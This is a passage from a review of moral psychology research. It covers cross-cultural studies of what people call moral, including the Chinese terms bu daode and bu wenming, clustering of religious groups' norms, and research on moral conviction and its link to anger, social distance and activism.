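Haidt's early study provides evidence on both sides. Participants mentioned harm in 28% to 51% of cases, although the researchers had written the stories to contain none. Gray can say that people look for a victim even when a story is meant to have none. But the differences between groups don't follow the pattern he predicts. In Recife, the two classes saw harm about equally often (40% and 41%), yet 70% of answers from one class and 26% from the other said the custom was wrong. A yes-or-no question may miss differences in how much harm people perceived. Even so, it is hard to see how perceived harm could explain a 44-point gap in judgments when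 the two classes barely differed on this measure of it.

A defender of the dyadic theory can always answer that people who say "nobody was hurt" still sense some harm. This may be true, but testing it requires a measure of perceived harm that doesn't just measure disapproval. Somebody who is revolted by an act may rate it as very harmful only to express how bad they think it is.

Moral foundations theory also has a measurement problem. People report on its standard instrument, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, how relevant considerations such as suffering or disgusting behavior are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. If the five foundations exist everywhere, the answers should fall into the same five groups everywhere. Wu and colleagues report that the five-part model lacks this consistency, called measurement invariance, especially outside rich Western countries. Researchers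 found this in Iran, among other places.

Mohammad Atari, Haidt and others therefore published a revised questionnaire in 2023, with six parts instead of five. It divides fairness into *equality* and *proportionality*. Suppose two friends run a market stall and one of them works twice as many hours. Someone who cares most about equality will want them to split the takings evenly, while someone who cares most about proportionality will want the friend who worked longer to get more. The old questionnaire put both under fairness, although a person who strongly favours one may oppose the other.

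The revision makes comparisons between countries safer, but it doesn't help settle whether people must see harm. A high purity score shows that people consider purity relevant to right and wrong, but not whether they would still think so if they were convinced that impurity hurts nobody. It also doesn't show whether they think purity rules hold everywhere, because the questionnaire doesn't include the criterion questions.

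Berniūnas and colleagues object more radically to both theories. Gray and Haidt disagree about how far the moral domain extends, but both assume that people everywhere separate moral norms from other norms. If people in some cultures don't, there is no fact about how many foundations their moral domain has. This seems right, but one could restate either theory as a claim about which acts people condemn most firmly, and that claim would still be worth testing.

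### Laughing in libraries

The theories are about moral judgment, but the concerns they describe may also shape ordinary rules of behaviour. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 such rules. Each rule paired one of 15 kinds of behaviour, such as flirting, crying or eating, with one of 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library or a job interview. Participants rated on a six-point scale how appropriate each pairing was.

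The researchers also asked participants what someone who disapproved of the behaviour would see as its main problem. The possible answers included *inconsiderate*, *vulgar* and *lacking in sense*. Participants judged kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema lacking in sense. Eriksson and colleagues connect inconsiderateness with the foundation of care and vulgarity with purity.

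To measure each society's moral concerns, researchers wrote nine dilemmas that set one moral foundation against another. For instance, people had to decide whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies scored higher if people put care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, above loyalty, authority and purity, which bind groups together. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

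These scores predicted everyday rules in much the way that moral foundations theory suggests. Each additional point went with appropriateness ratings 0.28 higher overall, so under the model Swedes would rate the average behaviour about 0.9 of a point more appropriate than Ethiopians would. High-scoring societies were especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but less tolerant of inconsiderate behaviour than their general permissiveness would suggest. These two additional effects were small, and the samples were not representative, since more than half of the participants were students. The results held when the researchers allowed for national wealth and for similarities between neighbouring societies.

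If cultures differ mainly because they hold different beliefs about harm, as Turiel argued in reply to Shweder, they should disagree about which behaviours are inconsiderate. Eriksson and colleagues divided the societies into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half and compared their answers across the 150 combinations. The two halves' answers correlated at .92 for inconsiderateness and .96 for vulgarity. The societies largely agreed about what was objectionable in a behaviour but differed in how much they minded it.

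This doesn't refute Turiel's reply about Bhubaneswar. The researchers chose behaviours that people do nearly everywhere, such as eating on a bus, and few societies have beliefs about how such acts affect the dead. The researchers also asked participants to rate what was appropriate. They didn't ask whether an act would be wrong in another country. But the findings do show that groups can share a view of what is wrong with an act and still have different rules about it.

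Eriksson and colleagues also compared their ratings with a survey from 2000–2003. Their model showed that people had become less tolerant of vulgarity. Flirting, for example, had become less acceptable in most of the 22 societies they compared. They had expected the opposite, because they assumed that concern for purity was declining worldwide. They suggest that dyadic morality might explain the change better than purity does. If people have become more considerate, they may object to vulgar behaviour because it offends others, even if they care less about whether it is impure.

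The explanation came after the result, and the result is uneven, since cursing had become slightly *more* acceptable on average. The survey also can't show which of the two concerns people had in mind, because they had to choose one main problem with each behaviour. Someone who thought flirting at a funeral was vulgar because it would upset the mourners had to choose between "vulgar" and "inconsiderate".

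## What do people call moral when asked directly?

When Haidt reported that people condemn harmless acts as immoral, his critics replied that he had asked the wrong questions. His supporters can make the same objection to research by Turiel's followers. In 1985, for example, Larry Nucci asked religious young people whether the rules of their religion could be changed and whether they held in other cultures, and used the answers to decide whether the young people regarded the rules as moral. Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, object that this method assumes what is in dispute. Supporters of moral foundations theory deny that those two features distinguish moral norms from other norms.

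*Delineating the Moral Domain in Moral Psychology* (Berniūnas, 2014) reviewed the competing positions and found little agreement on a definition of morality that would settle the dispute. Machery thought that the dispute over whipping and over eating dogs had left Turiel's task unable to show whether people everywhere distinguish moral norms from others, and that researchers needed another approach. They could ask participants to sort norms into moral and nonmoral themselves.

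Researchers use two main methods to ask people what they consider moral. In *direct classification*, participants are given a set of acts or norms and say which are moral. In *free listing*, participants give their own examples, and researchers count how often each one appears. Cognitive anthropologists have long used free listing to study how a group understands a category.

### Spitting and killing

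Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Immorality East and West*, used both methods. They first asked university students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". The students gave 1,259 usable examples, which the researchers sorted into 46 categories.

Stealing and lying were among the most common categories in all five cities, but the lists otherwise differed a good deal. In Vancouver, 18% of the examples were about stealing, 11% about harming others and 8% about killing, which Chinese students almost never mentioned. In Shanghai, the two largest categories were littering (8%) and spitting on the street (7%), and students also mentioned swearing and not giving up a seat on the bus. In Beijing, failing in one's duties to one's parents was among the most common categories.

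Free lists show what comes to mind first, and a student in Shanghai has probably seen littering far more often than murder. Buchtel and her colleagues therefore chose 26 behaviours from the lists and asked 480 new students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and Beijing to label each one "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". The table shows how many students chose "immoral" for some of these behaviours.

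| Behaviour | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |
| Stealing someone's belongings | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Reading someone's diary without permission | 63% | 81% | 83% |
| Having casual sex with many people | 17% | 76% | 64% |
| Being disrespectful to one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Swearing loudly in public | 16% | 35% | 75% |
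| Spitting in the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |

The Beijing students who didn't call killing immoral all chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word". Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students see killing as a matter for the law and too extreme to be about morality. In the Confucian tradition, people develop good character through everyday courtesy, and criminal law is for those whose behavior is far from civil.

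The wording of the options also makes 42% hard to interpret. Some of the Beijing students may have thought that killing is immoral but said that "immoral" isn't the best word for it because the word is much too weak. The three options gave them no way to express this view.

The students may have called spitting immoral because they thought it harmed society as a whole. In a third study, 128 Americans and 315 people from mainland China sorted the same 26 behaviours, then rated how harmful and how uncivilised each one was on six-point scales. For each participant, the researchers compared the behaviours labelled "immoral" with those labelled wrong but not immoral. On average, Americans rated the immoral ones 1.65 points more harmful and 0.69 points more uncivilised. Chinese participants rated them 0.36 points more harmful and 0.84 points more uncivilised.

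The averages for each behaviour show the same pattern. Among the Chinese, the share of people who called a behaviour immoral correlated at .83 with its incivility rating and at only .27 with its harm rating. Among the Americans, the correlation was .75 for incivility and .92 for harm. The two groups largely agreed about which behaviours were harmful (.80), so disagreement about harm can't explain why they used "immoral" so differently. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray had earlier found that Americans mostly list harmful acts when asked for moral wrongs, and cited this in support of the dyadic theory. The Chinese answers suggest that this result may not hold for people who use the word "immoral" differently from Americans.

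The two groups hardly agreed about which behaviours were uncivilised (.14). Americans' ratings of incivility were closely related to their ratings of harm (.80), perhaps because English speakers also use "uncivilised" for barbarity. Chinese ratings of the two were almost unrelated, so the two groups may not have been rating the same quality. This uncertainty affects any comparison of how much incivility matters in the two countries, but not the finding that immorality and harm are weakly linked in China.

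### Does *bu daode* mean "immoral"?

The Chinese participants saw *bu daode* in place of "immoral", so the comparison fails if that is a bad translation. To check the translation, Buchtel and colleagues consulted several dictionaries and the official names for moral education, and surveyed 47 bilingual Chinese students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 students asked to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode* and one wrote a variant of it. The other 31 chose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all of them picked *bu daode*.

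This shows that *bu daode* is the standard translation, but it may still be a rough one. Bilingual people have to choose something, and they may have learned the pairing from the same dictionaries the researchers consulted.

Buchtel and her colleagues conclude from the Hong Kong answers that the choice of word can't be the whole explanation. Students there answered in Chinese and saw the same Chinese word as students in Beijing and Shanghai. Yet in the free lists, the frequencies of their examples correlated more strongly with those from Melbourne (.58) and Vancouver (.40) than with those from Beijing (.22) and Shanghai (.15). The researchers attribute this to Hong Kong's mixed Chinese and Western heritage, especially in moral education.

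That seems right, but it doesn't show that *bu daode* means the same thing everywhere. Londoners and New Yorkers use the word "pants" for different garments. Students in Hong Kong may likewise have learned to use *bu daode* much as English speakers use "immoral". If so, the cultural difference would be real, but part of it would be a difference in what people mean by the word.

### "Immoral" and "uncultured"

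Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, compared pairs of words within each language. English speakers often contrast what is immoral with what is merely bad manners. If *bu daode* has the same role as *immoral*, Mandarin speakers should draw a similar contrast between *bu daode* and *bu wenming*, which means uncultured or uncivilised.

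The researchers asked roughly 350 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania to list at least five behaviours. About half listed immoral behaviours and the rest uncultured ones. Killing was on 82% of the American lists of immoral behaviours, followed by stealing at 78%. Only one of the 57 Chinese participants who listed *bu daode* (immoral) behaviours mentioned killing. The most common items on those 57 lists were being loud in public (49%), littering (47%) and spitting (42%).

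Those three were also the most common *bu wenming* behaviours. The two Chinese lists shared seven of their ten most frequent items, the two Lithuanian lists shared three, and the two American lists shared only one, stealing. Among the twenty most frequent items, the overlap was twelve for Chinese, five for Lithuanian and two for English.

Some of the contrast between countries may come from the choice of the word "uncultured". Americans listed farting, burping and picking one's nose, which suggests they were thinking of a lack of refinement. If the researchers had asked about "inconsiderate" behaviour, the American lists might have overlapped more. The Lithuanian lists show a fairly clear contrast in another language, but the Lithuanian and Chinese participants were mostly recruited through universities, while the Americans came from a website that offers small paid tasks.

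Dranseika and his colleagues tested whether two other Chinese terms correspond better to "immoral". One was *bu lunli*. Chinese academics sometimes use *lunli* to translate "ethics", and its older meaning is close to "the pattern of human relations". When 52 people listed behaviours that are *bu lunli*, many mentioned insults, fighting, adultery and failing in duties to one's parents. Of the behaviours they listed, only stealing and adultery were also among the ten most common American examples of immorality.

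*Bu hefa*, which means "illegal", came closer to the American idea of "immoral". Stealing, rape, killing and cheating were among the five most common examples that 58 participants gave, and Americans had put the same four among their top five immoral acts. But the participants also listed breaking traffic rules and drunk driving, and *bu hefa* is not a translation of "immoral". Dranseika and colleagues suggest that the match may be accidental, since the law forbids the worst moral wrongs along with much else, or that the modern Western idea of morality may itself be modelled on law, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1958.

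No single Chinese term in these studies applies to the same range of acts as "immoral". Mandarin seems to have one word for offences against public propriety, another for offences against relatives and other particular people, and a third for crimes. English speakers can call some offences of each kind "immoral".

### A Mongolian word and some lists without one

Mongolians had no word for "morality" before the Soviet period. *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"* (Berniūnas, 2019) describes how they gained one in the early twentieth century, when the idea arrived from Europe through Russian. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Translators combined *yos*, an old word for custom, rule and etiquette, with *surtakhuun*, roughly "things that have been taught". *Yos* covers how to treat guests and elders, how to avoid disturbing the land, and where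 to sit in a tent. *Yos surtakhuun* is now an everyday expression, used in interviews on Mongolian media websites and in popular children's books.

Berniūnas asked 95 people, mostly students at the National University of Mongolia, to list behaviours. One group listed examples of *yos surtakhuun* and the other examples of its opposite. Respect was the most prominent idea in their answers, and they did not typically mention harm or unfairness. They listed only about three items each, possibly because the task came at the end of a long questionnaire. They might have mentioned harm if they had kept going.

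The Mongolian case shows why a dictionary is a poor guide. *Yos surtakhuun* is the official translation of "morality", but it has kept many of the associations of the older word. The case also shows that a free list can miss a great deal. In *Are there different moral domains?* (2016), by Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, the Mongolians who answered Turiel's questions gave the moral pattern of answers for all five of Haidt's domains, including harm and fairness. Mongolians evidently think it is wrong to hurt people whatever the authorities say, even if this is not what they think of first when asked about *yos surtakhuun*.

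Researchers can avoid the problem of translating "moral" by asking what makes someone a good or bad person. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that many languages have no word for "moral", or even for "right" and "wrong", but that every language has words for "good" and "bad". Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2018) put the question to more than 600 people at eight field sites, including foragers, small-scale farmers and herders. They then compared the answers with behaviour in an economic game in which players could secretly break the rules to favour some people over others. Participants who had mentioned honesty or dishonesty were slightly more inclined to play fairly.

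So free lists can have a weak connection with conduct. But a question about good and bad people is broader than a question about morality. Someone might praise a good person for hard work or good humour without regarding either as a moral matter. These lists can therefore show what people admire, but not where they would draw the line between moral and nonmoral, or whether they would draw one.

### Twenty norms and two questions

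Levine and colleagues wanted to find that boundary without telling participants where it might be. They used the questionnaire that Machery had designed with Stich and Joseph Henrich. Its 20 norms, taken mostly from ethnographic databases, include that people should not hurt animals merely for amusement, that men should wear colourful shirts on public holidays, and that thieves should have their hands cut off.

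For each norm, participants first rate how much they agree that people in their own country should follow it, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They then rate whether that judgment is a moral judgment, from −3 ("clearly not") to 3 ("clearly is"). The first question is there only to give participants a judgment to classify.

The first study compared 690 philosophers, recruited through philosophy blogs, with 199 other residents of the United States, who were mostly liberal and not very religious. The researchers analysed the answers to the second question with *hierarchical clustering*, which builds up groups of norms that participants rated similarly. Suppose three respondents give these ratings.

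| Norm | Respondent 1 | Respondent 2 | Respondent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't kill for no reason | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Don't hurt animals for amusement | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Wear colourful shirts on holidays | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Don't eat pasta with your fingers | −2 | −3 | −1 |

The program finds the distance between two norms by squaring the difference between each respondent's two ratings and adding up the squares. The distance from killing to hurting animals is 0² + 1² + (−1)² = 2, and the distance from killing to colourful shirts is 6² + 5² + 5² = 86.

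The program first joins the closest pair, killing and hurting animals. It then joins the next closest, shirts and pasta, at a distance of 6. To measure the distance between the two groups, it averages the distances for every pair with one norm from each group: (86 + 70 + 88 + 66) / 4 = 77.5. If it now joined the groups, the distance would jump from 6 to 77.5. Researchers stop just before a sudden jump like this, which here leaves two clusters. They call the cluster with the higher average rating the moral one.

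The real answers also formed two main clusters. One contained norms about unjustified harm and interference with people's freedom, and the other contained norms about prudence, authority and ways of life. Although philosophers had failed for decades to agree on a definition of "moral", as a group they sorted the norms into the same two clusters as other Americans did.

To check that the name "moral" fit the first cluster, Levine and colleagues asked another 143 Americans to imagine someone violating 16 of the norms (or following a norm, if most Americans in the first study had rejected it). Participants rated how wrong, serious and harmful the act was, how much blame and punishment the person deserved, how much shame, guilt, anger and disgust the act would produce, and how much it would bother them. Norms from the moral cluster scored higher on all ten measures.

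This is weaker support than it may seem, because the clusters may reflect how serious the acts are rather than whether people consider them moral wrongs. One cluster included executing a murderer's innocent relative, and the other included eating pasta with one's fingers. Any ten questions about how bad an act is would separate those two. Levine and her colleagues also say theorists generally agree that an authority can't cancel a moral norm, but they didn't ask participants about authority. A better check would include grave wrongs that few people consider moral wrongs and trivial acts that people do consider moral wrongs.

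### Five groups of Americans

For the main study, two members of each of four religious communities listed norms that people in their community follow, without knowing the study's purpose. The researchers picked ten norms at random for each religion. These included marrying another Jew (Jewish), giving a tenth of one's income to the church (Mormon), eating only halal meat (Muslim), and using only the right hand for eating (Hindu). The researchers added ten other norms, mostly from the first study, for a total of 50. About 50 people from each religion and 50 secular people answered the two questions about each norm.

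The secular participants' moral cluster contained only eight norms, all concerned with harm, justice or rights. Five came from the researchers' own list, and one each from the Jewish, Mormon and Muslim lists. The Jewish participants' moral cluster contained the same eight. Seven of the ten Jewish norms formed a separate group within their nonmoral cluster, so these participants seemed to regard them as special but not as moral.

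The Mormon participants' moral cluster contained those eight norms and seven more from the Mormon list. The Muslim participants' cluster contained seven of the eight and nine of the ten Muslim norms. In the Mormon cluster, religious norms were grouped separately from norms about matters such as killing, but in the Muslim cluster they were mixed together. The Hindu participants' data showed no clear clusters. A replication with new participants from all five groups had the same main results.

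Turiel's school predicts that religious people draw the moral boundary around harm, justice and rights, as secular people do. The Jewish results fit this prediction. The Mormon and Muslim results instead fit the prediction of moral foundations theory that religion widens the moral domain. Both theories treat religious people as alike in this respect.

Politics doesn't seem to explain the differences, since the Jewish and Muslim participants did not differ significantly in their political attitudes. Levine and colleagues suggest that it may matter whether a religion seeks converts. Mormons and Muslims want other people to adopt their practices, while Jews generally don't. This fits with Nucci and Turiel's finding that Orthodox Jewish children didn't think certain religious rules applied to everyone. Perhaps Americans hesitate to call a rule moral if they think it binds only their own community.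 But many explanations could fit a sample of only four religions, and the groups also differed in ethnicity, immigration history and education.

Machery had earlier reported that Hindi seems to have no translation of "moral". But the absence of clusters among Hindus can't show that any individual Hindu fails to distinguish moral norms from others, because the method combines the answers of everyone in a group. Suppose that three Hindus from different traditions give the following ratings.

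| Norm | Respondent 1 | Respondent 2 | Respondent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worship cows | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Eat with the right hand | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Leave a donation at the temple | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't wash your hair on Saturdays | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Each of them separates the norms as sharply as possible, with two on either side of the line. But every pair of norms is 72 apart, so the program has no basis for grouping them. Levine and her colleagues note that their Hindu participants came from different sects and that a larger sample might have shown clearer clusters. Individual responses could help explain why the clusters were unclear. If most Hindus used the ends of the scale, they would be drawing lines in different places, whereas answers mostly near the middle would mean that the lines were faint or missing.

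Language is another difficulty. Over 90% of the Jewish, Mormon and secular participants were native speakers of English, compared with 66% of the Muslims and 36% of the Hindus, and everyone answered in English. All were highly competent in English, but someone who grew up with another language may associate "moral" with a word from that language that covers a different range of things.

The right number of clusters is also unclear. Before any results were available, Machery wrote that finding more than two would suggest that people don't divide norms into moral and nonmoral ones. The Muslim participants' answers formed three clusters, one with just three norms, and Levine and her colleagues still treated the highest-rated cluster as moral. They were probably right, since people can separate moral norms from the rest and also divide the rest into groups. But it means that the researchers,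 as well as the participants, helped decide what counted as a moral cluster.

### A word or a kind of thought?

These findings might show only that "immoral" and *bu daode* are poor translations of each other. Dranseika and colleagues say they would be content with this conclusion, which would at least be a warning to translators. They also think their results reveal something about moral thinking, which is harder to establish.

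Their first argument is that free listing is a standard way to find the prototypes around which people organise a category. That is true, but a prototype is only the most typical example. Hardly any English speakers asked to name birds will say "penguin", although they know that a penguin is a bird. In the study by Buchtel and colleagues, 42% of the Beijing students called killing immoral when they saw it on a list, even though Chinese students almost never came up with it themselves.

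The second argument is stronger. In *Moralization East and West*, Dranseika and his colleagues asked Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants whether various transgressions would be wrong whatever the authorities thought, and whether they would be wrong in other places. Participants could answer these questions without using the word "moral". The Chinese gave the moral pattern of answers more often than the Americans for acts that psychologists usually consider conventional. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019), in *Beyond the moral domain*, likewise found that people in Shenyang had strong convictions about uncultured behaviour. So the closeness of morality and manners in China is not only a matter of vocabulary.

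But the same studies undermine the other half of the contrast. People in Shenyang also had strong convictions about harmful acts, and in *Moralization East and West* Chinese participants were, if anything, slightly more likely than the others to give the moral pattern of answers in Haidt's domains, which include harm. A researcher who relied on the word *bu daode* might place killing at the edge of what Chinese people consider moral, while one who used criterion judgments would place it near the centre. The most natural explanation is that people in China consider a wide range of norms binding regardless of permission, and use *bu daode* mainly for those that concern civility.

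Dranseika and his colleagues take a third argument from Machery. If distinguishing moral from nonmoral norms were a basic feature of the human mind, he would expect every language to have a word for the distinction, just as every language has words for "good", "bad" and "ought". The argument is suggestive at best, because people make many distinctions that they have no single word for. English speakers can tell an aunt by blood from an aunt by marriage, for example, even though English has no ordinary word for the difference.

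Those who prefer direct questions can also reply that a test based on a theory assumes what it is meant to establish. Levine and colleagues argue that when Haidt and his colleagues write about "moral" differences between cultures, their theory has to fit what ordinary people count as moral, unless they are using the word in a technical sense. In that case, they should say what that sense is and why we should care about it.

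A follower of Turiel could accept the second half of this and claim to have found a category that matters whatever people call it, just as botanists count tomatoes as fruit. Levine and her colleagues reply that the evidence shows Turiel's features don't reliably occur together. Their reply rests on the disputed studies of whipping and similar harms, so asking people how they use the word "moral" doesn't settle the argument.

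Asking people directly also relies on theoretical assumptions. Researchers who work in one language use the word "moral" to define what they are studying, while those who work in several have to judge which words are equivalent. Buchtel and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of equivalent words defines what they are comparing. The method is most reliable when it compares native speakers of the same language, as Levine and her colleagues did with their secular, Jewish and Mormon participants.

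The most helpful evidence would show that people treat the norms they call moral differently in some other way. Machery describes an experiment by Chiara Lisciandra and colleagues that could be adapted to test this. Dutch participants judged in private how wrong various acts were. Later the researchers told them that their answers had been lost, and asked them to judge the acts again in front of other people, who were secretly working for the researchers and answered first. Participants moved towards the group's view on all kinds of acts, but less so on acts such as rape, which the researchers had classified as moral wrongs.

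Machery proposes to repeat this using the participants' own classification. If people in several countries held out longest against the group on the norms they themselves call moral, the word "moral" would mark a difference in how they think. In Beijing, students would then have to give way more easily about killing than about spitting in the street. Buchtel and her colleagues find it strange to imagine that people there would shun a murderer less than someone who spits, and it would be just as strange if they were easier to talk out of condemning the murderer.

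## Why does one person see a moral question where another sees a preference?

Two Americans, Nina and Frank, strongly oppose a plan to cut Social Security pensions. Nina thinks the country promised these pensions to people who spent their working lives paying for them, and that breaking the promise would be wrong. Frank is 63 and was counting on the money. If a pollster asks which policy they prefer and how strongly, they will give the same answers. Luttrell and Togans (2021) describe a similar pair, in which one person objects to eating meat because they think producing it is immoral, while the other just dislikes the taste.

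If Nina and Frank grew up on the same street, culture, religion and schooling can't explain this contrast. The plan can't explain it either, since both are judging the same one. To study such differences, the social psychologist Linda Skitka asks people about their *moral conviction*, meaning how much they think an attitude is based on their sense of right and wrong.

### Measuring conviction

Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, object to researchers deciding in advance which issues are moral. One team had concluded that American voters in 2004 cared more about the Iraq war and the economy than about moral issues, which the team defined as abortion and gay marriage. The team hadn't asked voters which issues they considered moral, so someone who voted against the war because they thought it was unjust killing would have counted as voting on a nonmoral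 issue.

For Skitka's standard question, people rate how much their feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The question uses a scale because Skitka and her colleagues think that seeing something as moral is a matter of degree. It relies on the word "moral", so it has the same translation problems as asking people to sort norms into moral and nonmoral.

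People usually feel strongly about what they consider moral, so a high score might show only that an attitude is strong. Researchers therefore measure strength separately. *No Compromise* (Ryan, 2014), for example, measures *extremity* as the distance of a person's answer from the neutral point of a seven-point scale, so strong supporters and strong opponents of a policy get the same score. It also measures *importance*, which is how much the issue matters to the person. Other studies add *certainty*, which is how sure the person is of being right.

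Suppose researchers want to know whether conviction makes people reluctant to live next door to someone who disagrees with them. They can fit an equation of this form:

reluctance = *a* + *b*₁ × conviction + *b*₂ × extremity + *b*₃ × importance + *b*₄ × certainty

Here *b*₁ is the expected difference in reluctance between two people whose attitudes are equally extreme, important and certain but who differ by one point in conviction. Nina and Frank match on those three measures, though they may differ by more than one point in conviction. If conviction were only another name for attitude strength, *b*₁ should be close to zero.

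This works only as well as the measures of strength do. If Nina and Frank both tick "very important" but the issue matters far more to Nina, an effect of importance may show up in the equation as an effect of conviction. Skitka and her colleagues partly answer this by noting that strength and conviction sometimes have opposite relationships with the same outcome, which would be odd if they were two rough measures of one thing.

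### Moral feelings about pensions

Political scientists have generally treated economic questions as nonmoral. Ryan tested this by asking 217 students and 472 Americans recruited online about five issues, two of them economic. Some people had moral convictions about Social Security and labour relations, and some had none about stem cell research, which scholars usually count as a moral issue.

He also asked how people felt towards those who disagreed with them. The table shows how closely moral conviction was associated with anger. Larger numbers mean a closer association.

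| Issue | Students | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Collective bargaining | .24 | .29 |
| Social Security | .17 | .23 |
| Same-sex marriage | .30 | .17 |
| Stem cell research | .22 | .16 |
| Troops in Afghanistan | .21 | .22 |

In the online sample, conviction was associated with anger at least as strongly on the two economic issues as on same-sex marriage. Across all five issues, conviction was much more weakly associated with fear (.02 for students and .06 online) than with anger (.16 and .17). So conviction goes mainly with the feelings people have towards someone they blame, rather than with unpleasant feelings in general.

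People often seem to disagree about whether an issue is moral, even for the standard examples. In 2008 Jennifer Wright and colleagues had people classify a range of issues, including abortion and the use of animals in medical research, and the participants did not all agree on any of them. Skitka and colleagues cite a survey in which 31% of Americans said that abortion is not a moral issue.

*Values in Context* (2024) found that people's moral foundations, such as purity and authority, may predict which side of an issue they take better than whether they hold their view as a moral conviction. Someone who cares a lot about purity, for example, may not have moral convictions about issues that involve it. The proposed explanation is that some foundations, such as authority, may reflect conventional values. A person might want children to obey their teachers without seeing this as a matter of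 right and wrong.

### Chairs, courts and majorities

Bauman and Helzer (2023), in *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others*, describe an experiment that Skitka, Bauman and Edward Sargis published in 2005. Students filled in a questionnaire about abortion at the start of the semester. Later, each came to a laboratory expecting to meet another student, and learned that this student was strongly pro-choice. Nobody was in the meeting room, but a jacket and a book bag lay on a chair. The experimenter acted surprised, asked the participant to take a chair from a stack, and went to look for the missing student. When he came back, he measured the distance between the two chairs.

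Students with stronger moral convictions about abortion put their chairs further away if they were pro-life and closer if they were pro-choice. Both results held after the researchers controlled for several measures of attitude strength. Wright and her colleagues later found the same with a pro-life student and with other issues.

The design also helps explain a conflicting result. Boris Bizumic and colleagues reported in 2017 that moral conviction was unrelated to prejudice. Skitka and colleagues point out that Bizumic's team hadn't considered whether participants agreed with the people they were rating. If the chair study had ignored which side each student was on, the students who moved closer would have partly cancelled out the ones who moved away.

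Moral conviction also predicts whether people accept authorities' decisions, which bears on the question about authority in Turiel's interviews. Before the US Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that states could decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide, Skitka and her colleagues asked people how legitimate they thought the Court was. After the ruling, opponents of assisted suicide with strong moral convictions tended to call it unfair and not binding, however legitimate they had thought the Court. Moral conviction was the best predictor of whether people thought the ruling fair and accepted it. The effect was independent of whether people also described their view as a religious conviction.

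Calling a ruling "not binding" is different from saying, as a child might, that a teacher's permission wouldn't make hitting all right. The child denies that authority can change what is wrong, while the person who rejects the ruling denies having to go along with it. Someone could easily think that a law is immoral but that citizens must obey it until they repeal it.

Skitka and Houston tried to change moral conviction instead of measuring it. Their participants read about a murder defendant who was clearly guilty, clearly innocent, or neither, and who was either killed by a vigilante before his trial or executed after a fair one. Participants thought his death was equally fair in both versions when he was clearly guilty, and equally unfair in both when he was clearly innocent. The trial made a difference only when his guilt was in doubt. Skitka and her colleagues conclude that people with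 moral convictions care about outcomes and not procedures. But the stories also changed how sure participants were of the facts. Since a trial is mainly useful for finding out what one doesn't already know, even somebody with no moral conviction might see little point in trying a man they know to be guilty.

In an experiment by Mullen and Nadler, people read about a legal decision that agreed with their moral convictions, went against them or had nothing to do with them. They then filled out a questionnaire and were told to return the pen. People were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their convictions than if it had agreed with them. They could have stolen it because they were in a bad mood or because they had lost respect for the law.

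Machery proposed an experiment in which people would have to defend the norms they call moral against a group that disagrees. Studies of how people respond to majorities come close to this. In 2012, Nicholas Aramovich and colleagues found that people with stronger moral convictions against torture yielded less to a majority who took the other side, even after controlling for attitude strength. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues had earlier found that people with strong moral convictions stand by their views in public. But these studies were about political issues, not everyday norms.

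People with stronger moral convictions about a cause or candidate are also more likely to vote or campaign, according to a meta-analysis by Skitka and others of 21 data sets covering 40 issues and 39,085 cases. The association was equally strong on the left and on the right. The large sample is better evidence that the association exists than that it is strong, because even a weak one would show up in so many cases.

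In three studies of campus disputes, including a strike by graduate assistants, Scott Morgan examined why moral conviction is linked to the intention to act. A feeling of obligation accounted for the link in all three, but the belief that protest would work did not. Frank might stay at home if he thought a march was hopeless, while Nina might go anyway. People with moral convictions are also less willing to compromise, as with the deals about sacred land. Ryan found that some gave up money to keep a group they disliked from benefiting.

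Most of this research is about politics, and most of it is American. But Skitka and her colleagues also found the link between conviction and social distance in China, and in Hungary, people with stronger convictions about the refugee crisis were more likely to protest, collect donations or work in the camps.

### One act, two questions

Any number of other differences between Nina and Frank could explain why they respond differently. Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012), in *The Importance of Moral Construal*, avoided this problem by having the same people judge some acts in moral terms and others in nonmoral terms.

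Participants saw more than a hundred acts, from murder and shoplifting to recycling and riding a bike. They rated half of the acts on how morally wrong or right it would be to do them, and gave the other half a *pragmatic* rating of how good or bad doing them would be for the participant personally. A computer assigned the acts to the two ratings at random. After each rating, participants said how many other people should do the same, from nobody to everybody. In the second and third experiments, they instead said whether the act should be universally prohibited or universally required.

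In the third experiment, every participant rated every act both ways, often switching between the two within seconds. Half of them gave *hedonic* ratings, of how pleasant the act would be, instead of pragmatic ones. The table shows how closely participants' own ratings predicted their answers about other people, and how long those answers took.

| Participants | Nonmoral rating | Link after moral rating | Link after nonmoral rating | Time after moral rating | Time after nonmoral rating |
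|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 students | Pragmatic | .93 | .83 | 1,254 ms | 1,443 ms |
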